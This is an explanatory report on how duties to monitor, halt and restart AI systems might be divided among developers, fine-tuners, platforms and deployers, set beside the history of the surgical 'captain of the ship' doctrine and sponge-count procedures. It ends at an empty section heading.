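# How to divide the duties to monitor and stop AI systems among developers, fine-tuners, platforms and deployers

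## The companies behind an AI system and what it means to monitor or stop it

An AI system in everyday use is usually the product of several companies. One trains the underlying model, another adapts it to a task, a third hosts it, and a fourth uses it on customers, patients or staff. When the system goes wrong, each may have seen part of the problem, and each may have had some way to stop it. How to divide the duties to monitor and stop the system among them is an open question in AI governance. The answer depends on who the companies are and what "oversight" requires of them.

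Four roles recur:

- The developer, often a company that people call a lab, trains the underlying model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developers.
- The fine-tuner trains an existing model further, or otherwise adapts it, for a particular use.
- The platform provider hosts models and gives others access to them. The cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft do this, and so does Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model.
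- The deployer puts the system to work in its own operations. The individual who uses or supervises it there is the human operator.

Names for these roles vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026) call the company that adapts a model the "deployer" and the firm that works with it the "user". The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and gives its terms their own legal definitions. Reed and colleagues also name a party outside the four roles, the recipient, who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

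### A health insurer's agent

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself and acts on the result, to assess and price applications for cover. A software firm made the agent by fine-tuning a lab's model on past insurance decisions, and a cloud platform hosts it. When the lab updates its model, the software firm repeats its fine-tuning on the new version, runs its usual tests and hands the result to the platform. From then on, the agent wrongly refuses some applicants because it treats illnesses they recovered from years ago as current.

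This can happen even if nobody was careless. The new model may have done better on all the lab's tests, and the software firm's tests may have included few applicants of this kind. The platform sees a service running at normal speed, and the insurer sees slightly more refusals than last month. Reed and colleagues describe a general pattern in which developers know their models' weak points but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they use the models but not where the models are weak. They add that some risks come from the interaction of parts that different companies supplied, and so appear only once the system is in use.

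Supply chains like the one in this case were already common among European insurers when EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed them, but an agent that refuses people by itself was ahead of most practice. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed, in 25 countries, already used generative AI, though mostly in trials, and they relied heavily on products and pre-trained models from outside suppliers. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, 21% of respondents fine-tuned models and 27% used them without changes. Only 84 of the 957 reported uses were agents, and most of those were at an early stage. Insurers expected wider use in underwriting, the assessing and pricing of applicants, within three to five years.

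### One company, several roles

One company can have several roles in the AI supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. Their data, drawn from public documents, also include IBM, which publishes its own models but rents OpenAI's when a client's application needs a larger one. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops models too, yet it has used OpenAI's through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. All three companies in that chain build models, but only OpenAI acts as the developer there.

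Duties therefore have to attach to roles. If the insurer fine-tuned the model itself, as about a fifth of the surveyed insurers do, it would have the duties of both fine-tuner and deployer. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes three kinds of supply chain: a company may build a system in-house, build on another firm's interface, or have a supplier build or fine-tune a system for it, as with the insurer's agent.

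### Three ways a model reaches a deployer

The simplest way for a deployer to use a model is through the developer's own interface. The deployer's software sends each request over the internet to the developer, whose computers run the model and send back an answer. The model stays under the developer's control, and every request passes through the developer's systems.

A cloud platform sits between the developer and the customer. It runs the model and provides the customer's log-ins, security settings and bills. These arrangements change quickly. Until April 2026 developers of applications had to go through Microsoft Azure for most OpenAI services, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By September Amazon (2026) was offering GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on its Bedrock service, which also carries models from Anthropic, Meta,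 Mistral and Amazon itself. Amazon tells customers that they need not agree to share their data with OpenAI. That will suit an insurer with medical records to protect, but it may also leave OpenAI unable to see how its model treats applicants. For two specialised cybersecurity models, Amazon promises a design in which nobody, including Amazon, can access customers' prompts or outputs.

With open weights, the deployer downloads the model's files and runs them on its own machines, so its requests need not reach the developer or the site that hosted the files. Anyone can also modify the files and publish the result, and many people do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and mapped their family trees. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants across five generations. Eighteen were made directly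 from IBM's original. Five of these were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were quantizations, copies that store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The other 128 descendants all came from two of those eighteen.

Information gets lost as developers build new models from existing ones. About a third of the models had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits, and the cards tended to become shorter and more formulaic from parent to descendant. Licences tended to become less restrictive, sometimes contrary to the parent model's terms. A deployer that uses a fourth-generation model may therefore know little about the limits of the earlier models or the uses their developers prohibited.

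### How long and how concentrated real chains are

Most recorded chains of fine-tuning are short. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started from 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, found 2,975 models that those applications used directly, and traced each model's ancestors and descendants, which gave them 109,211 models. Most of the chains had two steps or fewer, though one family, which began with a model from the Canadian developer Cohere, ran to 40. Just 161 models gave rise to 98,436 others, about 90% of the total. These figures depend on what people chose to declare when they uploaded a model, and only 2,008 of the applications named a model at all, so the real chains may well be longer.

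Cen and colleagues traced ties between organisations. They searched Google for the partnerships and deals of 36 large model providers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The results cover about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 excluding those that rarely appear. The researchers tried to verify 50 relationships by hand and found 45 fully correct and one partly wrong. They could not check the other four.

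Among companies, the best-connected tenth held 80% of the ties. In the part of the network that concerns models, they held almost 85%. Cen and colleagues also computed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration. If *s*ᵢ is company *i*'s share of all the ties, the index is

H = Σ *s*ᵢ²

and 1/H is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same value. For models, 1/H came to 27.6 in a network of 1,204 companies.

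Some of this follows from the method, since a search that starts with 36 companies will mostly find ties to those 36. The count also ignores how much money each tie is worth, and Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. But the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) provides similar evidence from a survey of financial firms, whose answers were not shaped by such a list. Outside suppliers accounted for a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44% of the model providers.

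So the chain of companies behind a deployer tends to be short and to lead back to one of a few developers and clouds. In the insurer's case, the lab's update has probably reached many other deployers in the same weeks, perhaps with the same fault, and no deployer can see the others' refusals.

### Four tasks inside "oversight"

Calls for oversight of AI usually run four tasks together.

| Task | What it takes | In the insurer's case |
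|---|---|---|
| Watching | Records of what the system does, and someone who reads them | Count refusals each week, by age and medical history |
| Judging that something is wrong | Knowledge of what the right answer would have been | Have a medical underwriter reread a sample of refusals |
| Stopping | A switch that works, and the right to use it | Turn the agent off, go back to the old version, or send all refusals to staff |
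| Allowing a restart | Evidence that the fault has gone, and someone entitled to accept it | Test the repaired agent on the applicants it had wrongly refused |

A company may be able to do one of these but not the next. A rise in refusals can mean a fault, a run of sicker applicants, or an agent that has become better at spotting false statements. Telling these apart takes someone who knows medicine and insurance. The platform may have excellent records of the agent's traffic, but it probably employs no such person. The insurer does, but if its underwriter finds the fault, the insurer can stop only its own use of the agent. Brown argued that deployers therefore need a channel for passing problems back up the chain to whichever supplier can best fix them. He also warned that small firms near the customer may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk.

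A duty to monitor is an obligation to look for signs that a system is failing or that someone is misusing it. It covers the watching and at least some of the judging. A duty to halt is an obligation to stop a system, or part of its use, when set conditions are met. Setting the conditions beforehand lets the parties do some of the judging in advance, when they are under less pressure. For example, the insurer and the software firm might agree that if refusals rise 20% above the previous quarter's level, a human will review every one.

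A person can also have a switch but lack stop authority, which is the right to halt work without first getting someone else's permission. For example, a clerk at the insurer may have a button that turns the agent off but need a manager's approval to use it. The fault then continues until the manager approves.

Restart authority, the right to decide that halted work may resume, is easy to forget. Reed and colleagues studied four regulatory regimes and found much the same stages in each: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, then improve the safeguards and correct what failed. Neither stopping nor restarting is a separate stage, yet restarting may be the harder decision. The insurer loses staff time every day the agent is off, and the software firm wants its product back in service, so both have reasons to call the problem solved, even though neither can look inside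 the lab's model to check.

### Duty and liability

A duty is something a company must do, such as reading the refusal figures every week, while liability determines who pays afterwards, when an applicant who went without cover brings a claim. The two often go together, since a company that neglects a duty may have to pay for the resulting harm, but not always. If the insurer makes every check it should and stops the agent on the day the fault shows, it has done its duty, but some applicants may still have lost weeks of cover. The law might make the insurer or the lab compensate them, or it might leave them with the loss. Another insurer might break its duty by skipping its checks for a year, yet face no claims because no one was harmed.

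Reed and colleagues would have regulators assign responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The regulated firm that uses the AI would still answer first. This is a sensible test for deciding who should monitor an AI system and who should stop it, but it is less obviously the right test for deciding who should pay for harm. An applicant with hospital bills needs a company that she can identify and that has the money, and this may not be the company best able to detect the fault.

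Surgery is a useful comparison because several skilled people, including a surgeon, an anaesthetist and nurses, work on one patient, who usually cannot monitor any of them. The staff have different training and notice different signs of trouble. Under the captain of the ship doctrine, courts once held the surgeon liable for the negligence of everyone assisting in the operating room. An obvious way to apply this to AI would be to hold either the lab or the insurer liable for everyone involved. The comparison is limited, however, because a surgical team shares a room and can speak up, whereas the lab and the insurer may never have communicated.

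## How surgeons came to answer for the whole operating room, and why most courts ended the rule

Traditionally, the patient in an American hospital chooses and pays the surgeon, while the hospital hires, pays and can dismiss the nurses and interns who help at the operation. If one of these assistants injures the patient, a court may have to decide whether the surgeon, the hospital or both should pay. In the middle of the twentieth century, courts in several states held the surgeon liable under the "captain of the ship" doctrine. Most courts that have considered the doctrine since about 1970 have rejected or narrowed it. The cases depend on who controlled the work and who could have stopped it, and the same questions arise about the lab, the software firm and the health insurer.

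### Paying for another person's negligence

People normally pay only for harm that they caused themselves. Under an exception called vicarious liability, a person is liable for someone else's wrong because of the relationship between them. The most common form is an employer's liability for employees. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the employer must pay even if it chose and trained the driver well. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer", and older judgments refer to employers and employees as masters and servants. Judges usually justify it by the employer's control over the work. In *Lewis v. Physicians Insurance Co. of Wisconsin* (2001), a case about a sponge left inside a surgical patient, Justice Wilcox called vicarious liability a "severe exception" that courts should impose only with caution.

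Control is harder to locate when one employer lends a worker to another. Suppose a crane company sends a crane and its driver to a building site, where the builder's foreman tells the driver what to lift and how. If the driver drops a beam on a passer-by, he may count as the builder's borrowed servant, and the builder may be liable although it never hired him. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *McConnell v. Williams* (1949) sets out the test:

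- The court asks who had the right to control the worker, both in what he did and in how he did it. The right is enough, even if nobody used it.
- It asks this about the particular act that caused the harm. The builder may borrow the driver for one task and not for the next.
- A worker can serve two masters at once, provided that serving one does not mean abandoning the other.
- If the evidence supports more than one answer, the jury decides.

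A court that applies this test faithfully can reach different results for different operating rooms, and even for two acts by the same nurse on the same morning.

### The intern and the silver nitrate

*McConnell* began with a difficult birth in December 1943. An obstetrician named Williams had agreed, for $200, to deliver Mrs McConnell's baby by caesarean section and to care for the child until the family doctor took over. He operated at the Jewish Hospital in Philadelphia, a charity where he was one of the chiefs of the obstetrical staff, and asked for an intern to assist him and look after the baby. The mother bled heavily during the operation. Williams handed the baby to the intern, who was to tie the cord and put silver nitrate in the baby's eyes.

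Pennsylvania required treatment of this kind for every newborn to prevent an eye infection. Silver nitrate is caustic, so only a drop or two should go in each eye, and the eyes should be rinsed immediately. A nurse testified that the intern squirted the solution from a syringe, put far too much into the right eye, and had not rinsed either eye by the time she left the room five or ten minutes later. The girl lost her right eye, and the left was permanently scarred.

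Her parents argued that the intern had been Williams's servant at that moment, and did not accuse Williams himself of any mistake. Suing the hospital would have been futile, because Pennsylvania, like most states then, gave charities immunity from claims over their employees' negligence. The trial judge ended the case after hearing the parents' evidence, without letting the jury decide.

The state's Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Williams was liable for what the intern did. Justice Stern, writing for the majority, relied on Williams's testimony that everyone in the operating room was subject to his orders. Until he left the room, Stern wrote, a surgeon was in the same complete charge of his assistants "as is the captain of a ship over all on board". If a jury agreed that Williams had the right to direct how the intern treated the baby's eyes, it could find that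 he had borrowed the intern and must pay. The court limited this reasoning to the operation itself, since nurses and interns who care for a patient on the ward afterwards work for the hospital alone.

The dissent disputed both the majority's facts and its logic. Williams had first asked for a different intern, who was off that rotation and passed the request to the colleague on duty, so Williams had hardly chosen the intern he got. The hospital trained and paid that intern, and Williams could not dismiss him. The dissent argued that if using the hospital's staff made them all the surgeon's servants, he would answer for the ambulance driver and the lift operators too. The majority's limit to the operating room partly answered this objection, but the dissent thought the limit arbitrary because Williams's contract with Mrs McConnell covered much more than the operation.

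The majority never cited the hospital's immunity as a reason. It did say that without the surgeon's liability the law would largely fail to provide "a means of redress" for injuries during operations. That was plainly true for a child whose parents could not sue the hospital.

### How a test of control hardened into a rule

Ten years later, in *Yorston v. Pennell*, the same court extended the idea to a surgeon who had delegated the operation. The patient was a construction worker with a nail in his leg and a doctor's note in his wallet forbidding penicillin. He showed the note to a junior intern, Rex, who was still a medical student. Pennell, the staff surgeon, looked at the X-rays, agreed on a plan and let a resident, Hatemi, operate. Hatemi told Rex to write up the patient's history, and Rex left out the allergy. Rex remembered it once the patient was in the operating room. He was not dressed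 to go in, so he asked the nurse anaesthetist from the door to add a note. Nobody could establish what she did. Hatemi ordered penicillin, and about a week later the patient had a stroke that left him with serious permanent damage.

The hospital, again a charity, had dropped out of the case because it was immune. Justice McBride, for the majority, upheld a verdict against Pennell, reasoning that he had borrowed the hospital's staff, either directly or through Hatemi. Hatemi was Pennell's agent because Pennell had chosen him to operate. Rex became a sub-agent when Hatemi asked him to take the history, and the nurse anaesthetist came under Hatemi's command during the operation. McBride treated Pennell himself as "present in contemplation of law". Jones (1959), dissenting in *Yorston v. Pennell*, objected that Pennell had neither employed nor paid the people at fault, could not dismiss them,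 and was not there when they erred. McBride did have some evidence of real control, though. Pennell had signed the charts as the attending doctor, billed for the operation, and cancelled the penicillin when a nurse called him the next morning.

The power to stop was even more prominent in two 1961 decisions about a man named Rockwell, who went into hospital for minor surgery on his right elbow. *Rockwell v. Stone* (Jones, 1961) recounts that a resident in the anaesthesia department injected sodium pentothal, a drug that puts patients to sleep, into or around an artery in his left arm instead of a vein. Rockwell cried out, and the arm turned white. Stone, the head of the department, came, thought it over and went ahead with the general anaesthetic. No one told the surgeon, Kaplan, who operated on the elbow without incident and learned of the injection more than two hours after it happened.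 Other treatment failed, and three days later surgeons had to amputate the arm.

A jury awarded $75,000 against both doctors, and the court upheld the verdict in *Rockwell v. Kaplan* (1961). Justice Bok gave two grounds for holding Kaplan liable. Kaplan could have been careless himself, by failing to notice or ask about the arm. He was also liable for Stone's negligence, because he had the right to control him. Bok relied on Kaplan's testimony that if he wanted the anaesthetic stopped and Stone disagreed, he would order Stone to stop and Stone would have to obey.

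By one estimate in the evidence, Rockwell reached the surgeon fifteen minutes after the injection, and the blood would clot about twenty minutes after its flow stopped. So Kaplan had the authority to order a stop and perhaps five minutes to use it, but he didn't know the one fact that would have given him reason to. The ruling also creates a bad incentive. If having the right to order a stop makes someone liable for whatever the other person does, a careful lawyer will advise against having it. A lab that could switch off an insurer's AI agent would face the same incentive.

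By this point the jury had less to decide. In *McConnell* the jury was to decide whose servant the intern was. In Kaplan's case the trial judge told the jury that Stone was Kaplan's agent, and the higher court approved because it considered the evidence undisputed. Yet in the companion opinion, published the same day, the court called Stone "captain of the ship" in the room where patients received their anaesthetic. The court thus treated both Kaplan and Stone as captains for the same mishap, even though it had accepted that Stone was Kaplan's agent.

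### Tonsic: one employee, two employers

Pennsylvania abolished charitable immunity in 1965, in *Flagiello v. Pennsylvania Hospital*. Six years later, its Supreme Court began to restore the jury's role by ruling in *Thomas v. Hutchinson* that a trial judge may not direct the jury's verdict on whether a surgeon is vicariously liable for assistants (Lawrence Pope, "Malpractice," *Duquesne Law Review*, 1971). The court said the captain-of-the-ship doctrine had always been just the borrowed servant test, adapted to the operating room.

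Hospitals had meanwhile begun using the doctrine to avoid liability. In 1963 a surgeon named Wagner removed part of Kathryn Tonsic's colon at Pittsburgh Hospital and left a clamp inside her. Two nurses and an intern, all hospital employees, assisted him, and none of them counted the instruments. The judge told the jury that the assistants had become the surgeon's servants "to the exclusion of the hospital". The jury awarded about $37,000 against Wagner and nothing against the hospital. Wagner had settled for $14,000 before the trial, so Mrs Tonsic could recover more only if someone else was also liable.

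In *Tonsic v. Wagner* (1974), Justice Manderino wrote that the trial judge had misread the precedent. *McConnell* allowed a jury to hold the surgeon liable, but it did not make him the only person liable, and it expressly accepted that one worker can serve two masters. The nurses might have been working for both Wagner and the hospital when they failed to notice the clamp. If so, both would be liable. The court ordered a new trial on the hospital's liability alone and kept the first jury's damages award.

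This decision left Wagner liable and merely made the hospital available as a second defendant, though later courts often list it among those that rejected the captain of the ship doctrine. Justice Pomeroy, dissenting, agreed with the majority on the law but saw no evidence that the hospital had any right to control its staff while Wagner operated. He also pointed out that the jury had found that the hospital was not careless in having no rule requiring an instrument count.

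### Sparger: a sponge count in Texas

The Supreme Court of Texas broke with the rule more completely. After Dr Sparger operated on Sylvia Caldwell at Worley Hospital, a sponge remained in her abdomen. The nurses had counted the sponges before the operation and again as Sparger was about to close the first layer of tissue, and had told him that the numbers matched. The jury found that the nurses had miscounted, that Sparger had not been careless, and that the nurses were not his borrowed servants in looking after the sponges. The intermediate appeals court nevertheless held him liable as captain of the ship. The hospital argued that he alone should pay, since the doctrine made the nurses exclusively his servants.

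Justice Pope, in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital, Inc.* (1977), called the doctrine "a false special rule of agency". He reasoned that a surgeon's presence in the room does not make him liable for everyone else there, and that a jury should decide who controlled a nurse just as it would for a crane driver. He blamed the phrase "captain of the ship", which judges had repeated until it became a rule. He also questioned whether the phrase was accurate even for ships, since a naval captain has supreme command but does not personally answer for each sailor's misconduct. The judges in *McConnell* had cited old shipping cases for the opposite view.

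The case depended heavily on the hospital's written manual, which made the nurses responsible for all counts, whoever the surgeon was. If a count came up short, they had to tell the surgeon and search. If the search failed, the patient had to have an X-ray, which the hospital paid for and the surgeon could not refuse. One of the nurses testified that they had counted because of the manual, without instructions from Sparger.

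Justice Johnson dissented, and the testimony he quoted is hard to dismiss. Sparger accepted that his judgment would prevail in a disagreement, and that he would have asked for a count if the nurses had not offered one. He had requested an extra count, which the manual did not require. One nurse said she was supposed to follow a surgeon's orders "without question". Johnson found it inconceivable that the nurses would have refused an order from Sparger because it conflicted with hospital procedure. He thought Sparger had the right to control the count, whatever the manual required.

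The court permanently rejected the doctrine but did not fully clear Sparger. On rehearing two months later, it sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether the jury's finding about the nurses went against the overwhelming weight of the evidence.

The court decided *Ramon v. Mani* (1977) on the same January day as its first *Sparger* ruling. Here too the nurses had miscounted, and the jury found that they worked for the hospital. But the jury also found the surgeon, Mani, negligent for not ordering an X-ray, which would have revealed the sponge. A Texas surgeon could therefore still be liable for failing to check, though no longer merely as captain.

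### Lewis: the patient who bore the loss

In 1993 Dr Seldera removed Norvin Lewis's gallbladder at Lakeland Medical Center in Wisconsin. Two hospital nurses counted the sponges four times and believed they had them all, but one was still inside Lewis. Seldera found it when he operated again almost twelve weeks later. Lewis's damages came to $150,000. The hospital accepted liability for its nurses, but the county owned it, and a state law capped claims against public bodies at $50,000. Lewis took the $50,000 and sued Seldera for the rest. He conceded that Seldera had not been negligent, in order to get a ruling on whether a surgeon was liable for the nurses' mistake.

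He won at first, before a trial judge who said that the doctor was "responsible for everything", but the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. Wilcox called the captain of the ship doctrine antiquated and said it arose because charitable immunity had left patients with nobody else to sue. Modern hospitals could insure themselves and were better placed to prevent their employees' mistakes. Hospital policy and the state's administrative code had assigned the counting to the nurses, and Seldera had not chosen them.

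Lewis was left with a third of his damages, which the court acknowledged was harsh. It added that if surgeons at public hospitals had to pay what the hospital could not, they would move to private ones. That argument was weak by 2001. According to a footnote in *Lewis*, Wisconsin had 156 general and special hospitals, of which only three were still government-owned once psychiatric hospitals were excluded, and Lakeland was no longer one of them. The better argument was that the legislature had set the cap, and a court should not get round it by making an innocent person pay the difference.

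### How good were the courts' reasons?

The end of charitable hospitals' immunity from lawsuits explains much of why most courts ended the rule. In 1914, the New York Court of Appeals held in *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* that a charitable hospital was not the master of its doctors and nurses, a position it abandoned in 1957. According to *Hospital Employees*, a guide from Louisiana State University, courts had protected charities because a judgment for one patient would use up money meant for treating many others. They then made the attending doctor answerable for hospital employees so that injured patients would have someone to sue. Once patients could sue the hospital, the rule was no longer needed for that purpose.

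But immunity cannot be the whole explanation. Pomeroy noted in his *Tonsic* dissent that some hospitals had never been charities, and that courts granted immunity only to hospitals that claimed it. *Lewis* also fits this account poorly. A hospital that pays $50,000 of a $150,000 loss is two-thirds immune, so if the doctrine existed to make up for immunity, it should have helped Lewis. The court refused to apply it, so its judges must also have thought it wrong in itself to charge a blameless surgeon for someone else's mistake.

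A second reason was that nurses and anaesthetists had become experts in their own right. According to LSU, the surgeon in the early days of surgery was usually the only doctor in the room, with one nurse to assist and another to give the anaesthetic. A surgeon who gives orders to a specialist anaesthetist may be less competent at the task than the anaesthetist. This is a strong objection to the ruling against Kaplan but a weaker one in the sponge cases, because counting sponges takes care but no expertise that a surgeon lacks. In *Sparger* and *Lewis*, the nurses' expertise mattered less than the fact that the hospital had assigned them the count in writing.

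Courts also said that a surgeon could no longer control everything that happened in the room. Oregon's Supreme Court gave this reason in 1972, and a footnote in Wilcox's opinion attributes the loss of control to specialisation and more sophisticated equipment. But surgeons had not controlled everything in earlier years either. While the intern treated the baby's eyes at a side table, Williams was packing a haemorrhaging uterus, and he testified that he was too busy to pay the baby any attention.

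Surgeons had the right to give orders in the operating room, though they never fully controlled what happened there. The borrowed servant test has always treated that right as enough to make them liable.

### What replaced the doctrine

Each professional now answers for their own negligence. The anaesthetist must give the anaesthetic competently, the nurses must count properly, and the surgeon must operate with reasonable care, which can include ordering an X-ray when something may be missing. The hospital pays for its employees' mistakes as any other employer would. If a surgeon actually controlled a nurse's work, a jury can still find that the surgeon had borrowed her and is liable for her negligence. Chief Justice Abrahamson stressed this in her concurring opinion in *Lewis* because she feared that readers would take the decision to mean that surgeons never answer for nurses. She added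 that a surgeon who should have supervised the nurses may be negligent whatever the hospital's manual says.

But many surgeons are not hospital employees, so a hospital that is liable only for its employees is not liable for an incompetent surgeon it allows to operate, or for a dangerous situation that its staff see and do not report. Courts filled this gap by giving the hospital its own duty to the patient. The leading case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 1965.

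Darling, who was eighteen, broke his leg playing college football. The doctor on emergency duty put the leg in a plaster cast, and soon afterwards the toes became swollen, dark and cold. Two weeks later the family moved him to another hospital, where surgeons eventually had to amputate below the knee. The doctor settled, and the jury found against the hospital. The Illinois court upheld the verdict on two grounds. The jury could find that the hospital had too few nurses able to recognise the failing circulation and report it to the administration and medical staff, who could overrule the doctor. It could also find that the hospital should have required a second opinion from its surgeons.

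Pennsylvania, where the captain of the ship had first appeared, adopted the same approach in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* in 1991. Linda Thompson was taking blood thinners when she arrived at the hospital after a car accident. She bled into her brain and was left partly paralysed, and she argued that the hospital had failed to oversee her treatment. The state's Supreme Court held that a hospital owes its patients four duties:

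- to take reasonable care to keep its buildings and equipment safe and adequate
- to select and retain only competent doctors
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
- to adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care.

Lawyers call a breach of these duties corporate negligence. The patient doesn't have to show that the careless doctor was an employee, but she must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem, and that its failure was a substantial factor in the harm. A hospital is therefore liable for ignoring a danger that a competent hospital would have noticed, but not for every mistake on its premises.

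Pennsylvania courts have left some duties with the doctor. In *Valles v. Einstein*, a radiologist had not obtained a patient's informed consent, meaning agreement after an explanation of the risks. An appeals court held in 2000 that the hospital was not vicariously liable, because it did not control how he did his radiology. The court relied on an earlier ruling that a hospital need not write policies on consent, since the surgeon is best placed to explain the risks to each patient. The hospital's duty to oversee care therefore does not cover tasks that depend on what one doctor knows about one patient.

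### Where the surgeon still answers for others

California has kept a version of the old doctrine. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 510. Derivative Liability of Surgeon* (2023), a model jury instruction, makes a surgeon responsible for the negligence of people who take an active part in the operation under the surgeon's supervision and control. This is close to the borrowed servant test, and a surgeon with no right to control the anaesthetist is generally not liable for the anaesthetist's mistakes. The Council notes that California's courts disagree about whether the doctrine survives. In 1982 an appeals court thought it unrealistic to suppose that a surgeon directly controls everything in a modern operating room.

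Another appeals court took the opposite view in 2006, in *Fields v. Yusuf* (which the Council lists as *Baumgardner v. Yusuf*). The judges reasoned that an unconscious patient can neither understand nor control what is happening, and reasonably expects the surgeon to look out for her. They considered this relationship enough to justify the doctrine. The end of immunity does not undermine their argument, because it depends on what patients expect. But a patient who knows that the hospital employs the nurses may reasonably expect the hospital to look out for her as well.

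Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning that whoever holds them stays liable even after giving the task to someone else. In *Ales v. Ryan* (1936), the California Supreme Court made the surgeon responsible for making sure every sponge was out before closing the incision, and said that "this duty cannot be delegated" (quoted in Healio, 2014). Liability for such a duty doesn't depend on who controlled the nurse, and a surgeon might have to pay even after checking everything a careful surgeon would check. Abrahamson noted that nobody had properly argued this theory in *Lewis*, so Wisconsin's court left it open.

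The captain of the ship doctrine also spared patients, who had been asleep, from having to work out who made the mistake. Courts can now help such patients through another doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an event that does not normally happen without it. Tort Talk's *A Sponge Left in the Gut Implicates Res Ipsa Loquitur Doctrine* (2014) describes a Pennsylvania patient who alleged that a surgical team had left a sponge inside him. The trial judge ruled for the defence without a trial, but the appeals court reversed the decision.

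In a case from the Philippines, the surgeon was plainly the right person to blame. According to Batas Natin's *Captain of the Ship Rule*, nurses told the surgeon, Ampil, that two pieces of gauze were missing, and he ordered the incision closed after a search failed to find them. The hospital argued that he was an independent consultant who alone should pay, but in 2007 the country's Supreme Court held the hospital liable together with him. The nurses had done their part by raising the alarm, but nothing obliged Ampil to wait. Under the manual at Worley Hospital, he could not have refused an X-ray.

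Critics of the doctrine's decline worry most about incentives. LSU accepts that judging each person separately reflects how operating rooms now work, but says it gives surgeons less reason to make sure everyone on the team is competent. Johnson argued similarly in his *Sparger* dissent that a surgeon who may have to pay for any negligence in the room will take every possible precaution against it. He would even have held a surgeon liable for failing to insist on the right to control, which would at least remove the temptation to avoid stop authority.

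Neither LSU nor Johnson offers evidence that surgeons supervised less after the doctrine ended, and the cases suggest that hospitals respond to incentives too. Pittsburgh Hospital had no rule requiring an instrument count in 1963, when Pennsylvania's charities were still immune from suit. Worley Hospital, which could be sued, had a detailed procedure and required an X-ray. Two hospitals prove very little, but a hospital can write one rule for every surgeon who operates there, which covers more operations than any one surgeon can supervise.

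## How surgical teams share checking and the right to stop

Surgical teams divide the checking through three procedures: the count of sponges and instruments, the pause before the incision, and the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist. Each gives someone other than the surgeon a say in whether the operation goes ahead. Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of operations before and after hospitals adopted checklists or team training, so there is evidence on how well shared duties work.

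### The count

The scrub nurse, who wears sterile clothing and hands the surgeon instruments, counts the surgical items at the operating table, and a colleague outside the sterile area, usually the circulating nurse, counts them too. According to *Surgical counting*, a guide to the procedure, they should count at least twice, when items come into use and at the end of the operation. If the totals differ, they count again, and the team can then take an X-ray before closing the wound.

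Under the WHO's checklist manual (2009), a nurse announces the result of the count aloud. If the numbers do not match, the nurse alerts the team, which searches the drapes, the rubbish and the wound or takes an X-ray. A mismatch therefore delays the end of the operation, but the manual names nobody to decide when the team has searched enough. In the Philippine case, the surgeon, Ampil, made that decision himself.

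A count that wrongly matches is harder to deal with, because it gives nobody a reason to stop. *Retained surgical sponges* analyses 319 reports of sponges that surgical teams left in patients between 2012 and 2017. Staff had counted the sponges in 247 of these cases and recorded the count as correct in 199 of those 247. The four Australian court cases in *Exploring Risk, Antecedents and Human Costs* that give the result of the final count follow the same pattern.

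When a count reveals a missing sponge, the team usually finds it and has nothing to report, so the reports consist largely of cases that counting missed. The four-in-five figure therefore doesn't measure how often a "correct" count is wrong, and nobody can work that out from the reports. The reports do show that counting more carefully after a mismatch would have prevented few of these injuries, since most involved no mismatch.

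A false match can arise at the start. If a pack labelled as ten sponges contains eleven and both nurses rely on the label, a final count of ten will match even with the eleventh still inside the patient. A recount will match too. The nurses in *Lewis* counted four times. An insurer and a software firm would have the same problem if both tested an AI agent on the same set of past applicants, because neither test would include a kind of applicant missing from the set.

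Counts can also miss fragments that break off an item. *Retained fragmented Raytec gauze eluding an alleged correct postoperative count* (Lizwan and Pang, 2025) describes a 69-year-old man in Singapore who had heart surgery. Every count was correct, but an X-ray afterwards showed two thin lines near his breastbone. Surgeons reopened his chest and found two strands, three and two centimetres long, that had come loose from pieces of gauze. Manufacturers put these strands in gauze to make it visible on X-rays. Every piece of gauze had come out, so no count of whole pieces could have found the fault.

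An X-ray works here because it can find a sponge that the count missed. Electronic detectors can too, by picking up a radio tag in each sponge. Staff used a detector in nine of the 319 cases, and it found the sponge in eight. In six of those, they scanned the patient after closing the incision and took the sponge out during the same procedure. In another, the count came out correct, the detector sounded its alarm, and the team ignored it. Nine cases are very few, and they don't show how often detectors give false alarms. False alarms might explain why a team would trust its own count over the detector.

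Surgical teams are most likely to skip the count when they are busiest. Nobody counted in 28 of the cases, and half of those were emergencies. *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* (Hariharan and Lobo, 2013) also lists emergencies and unexpected changes of procedure among the risk factors.

### The pause before the incision

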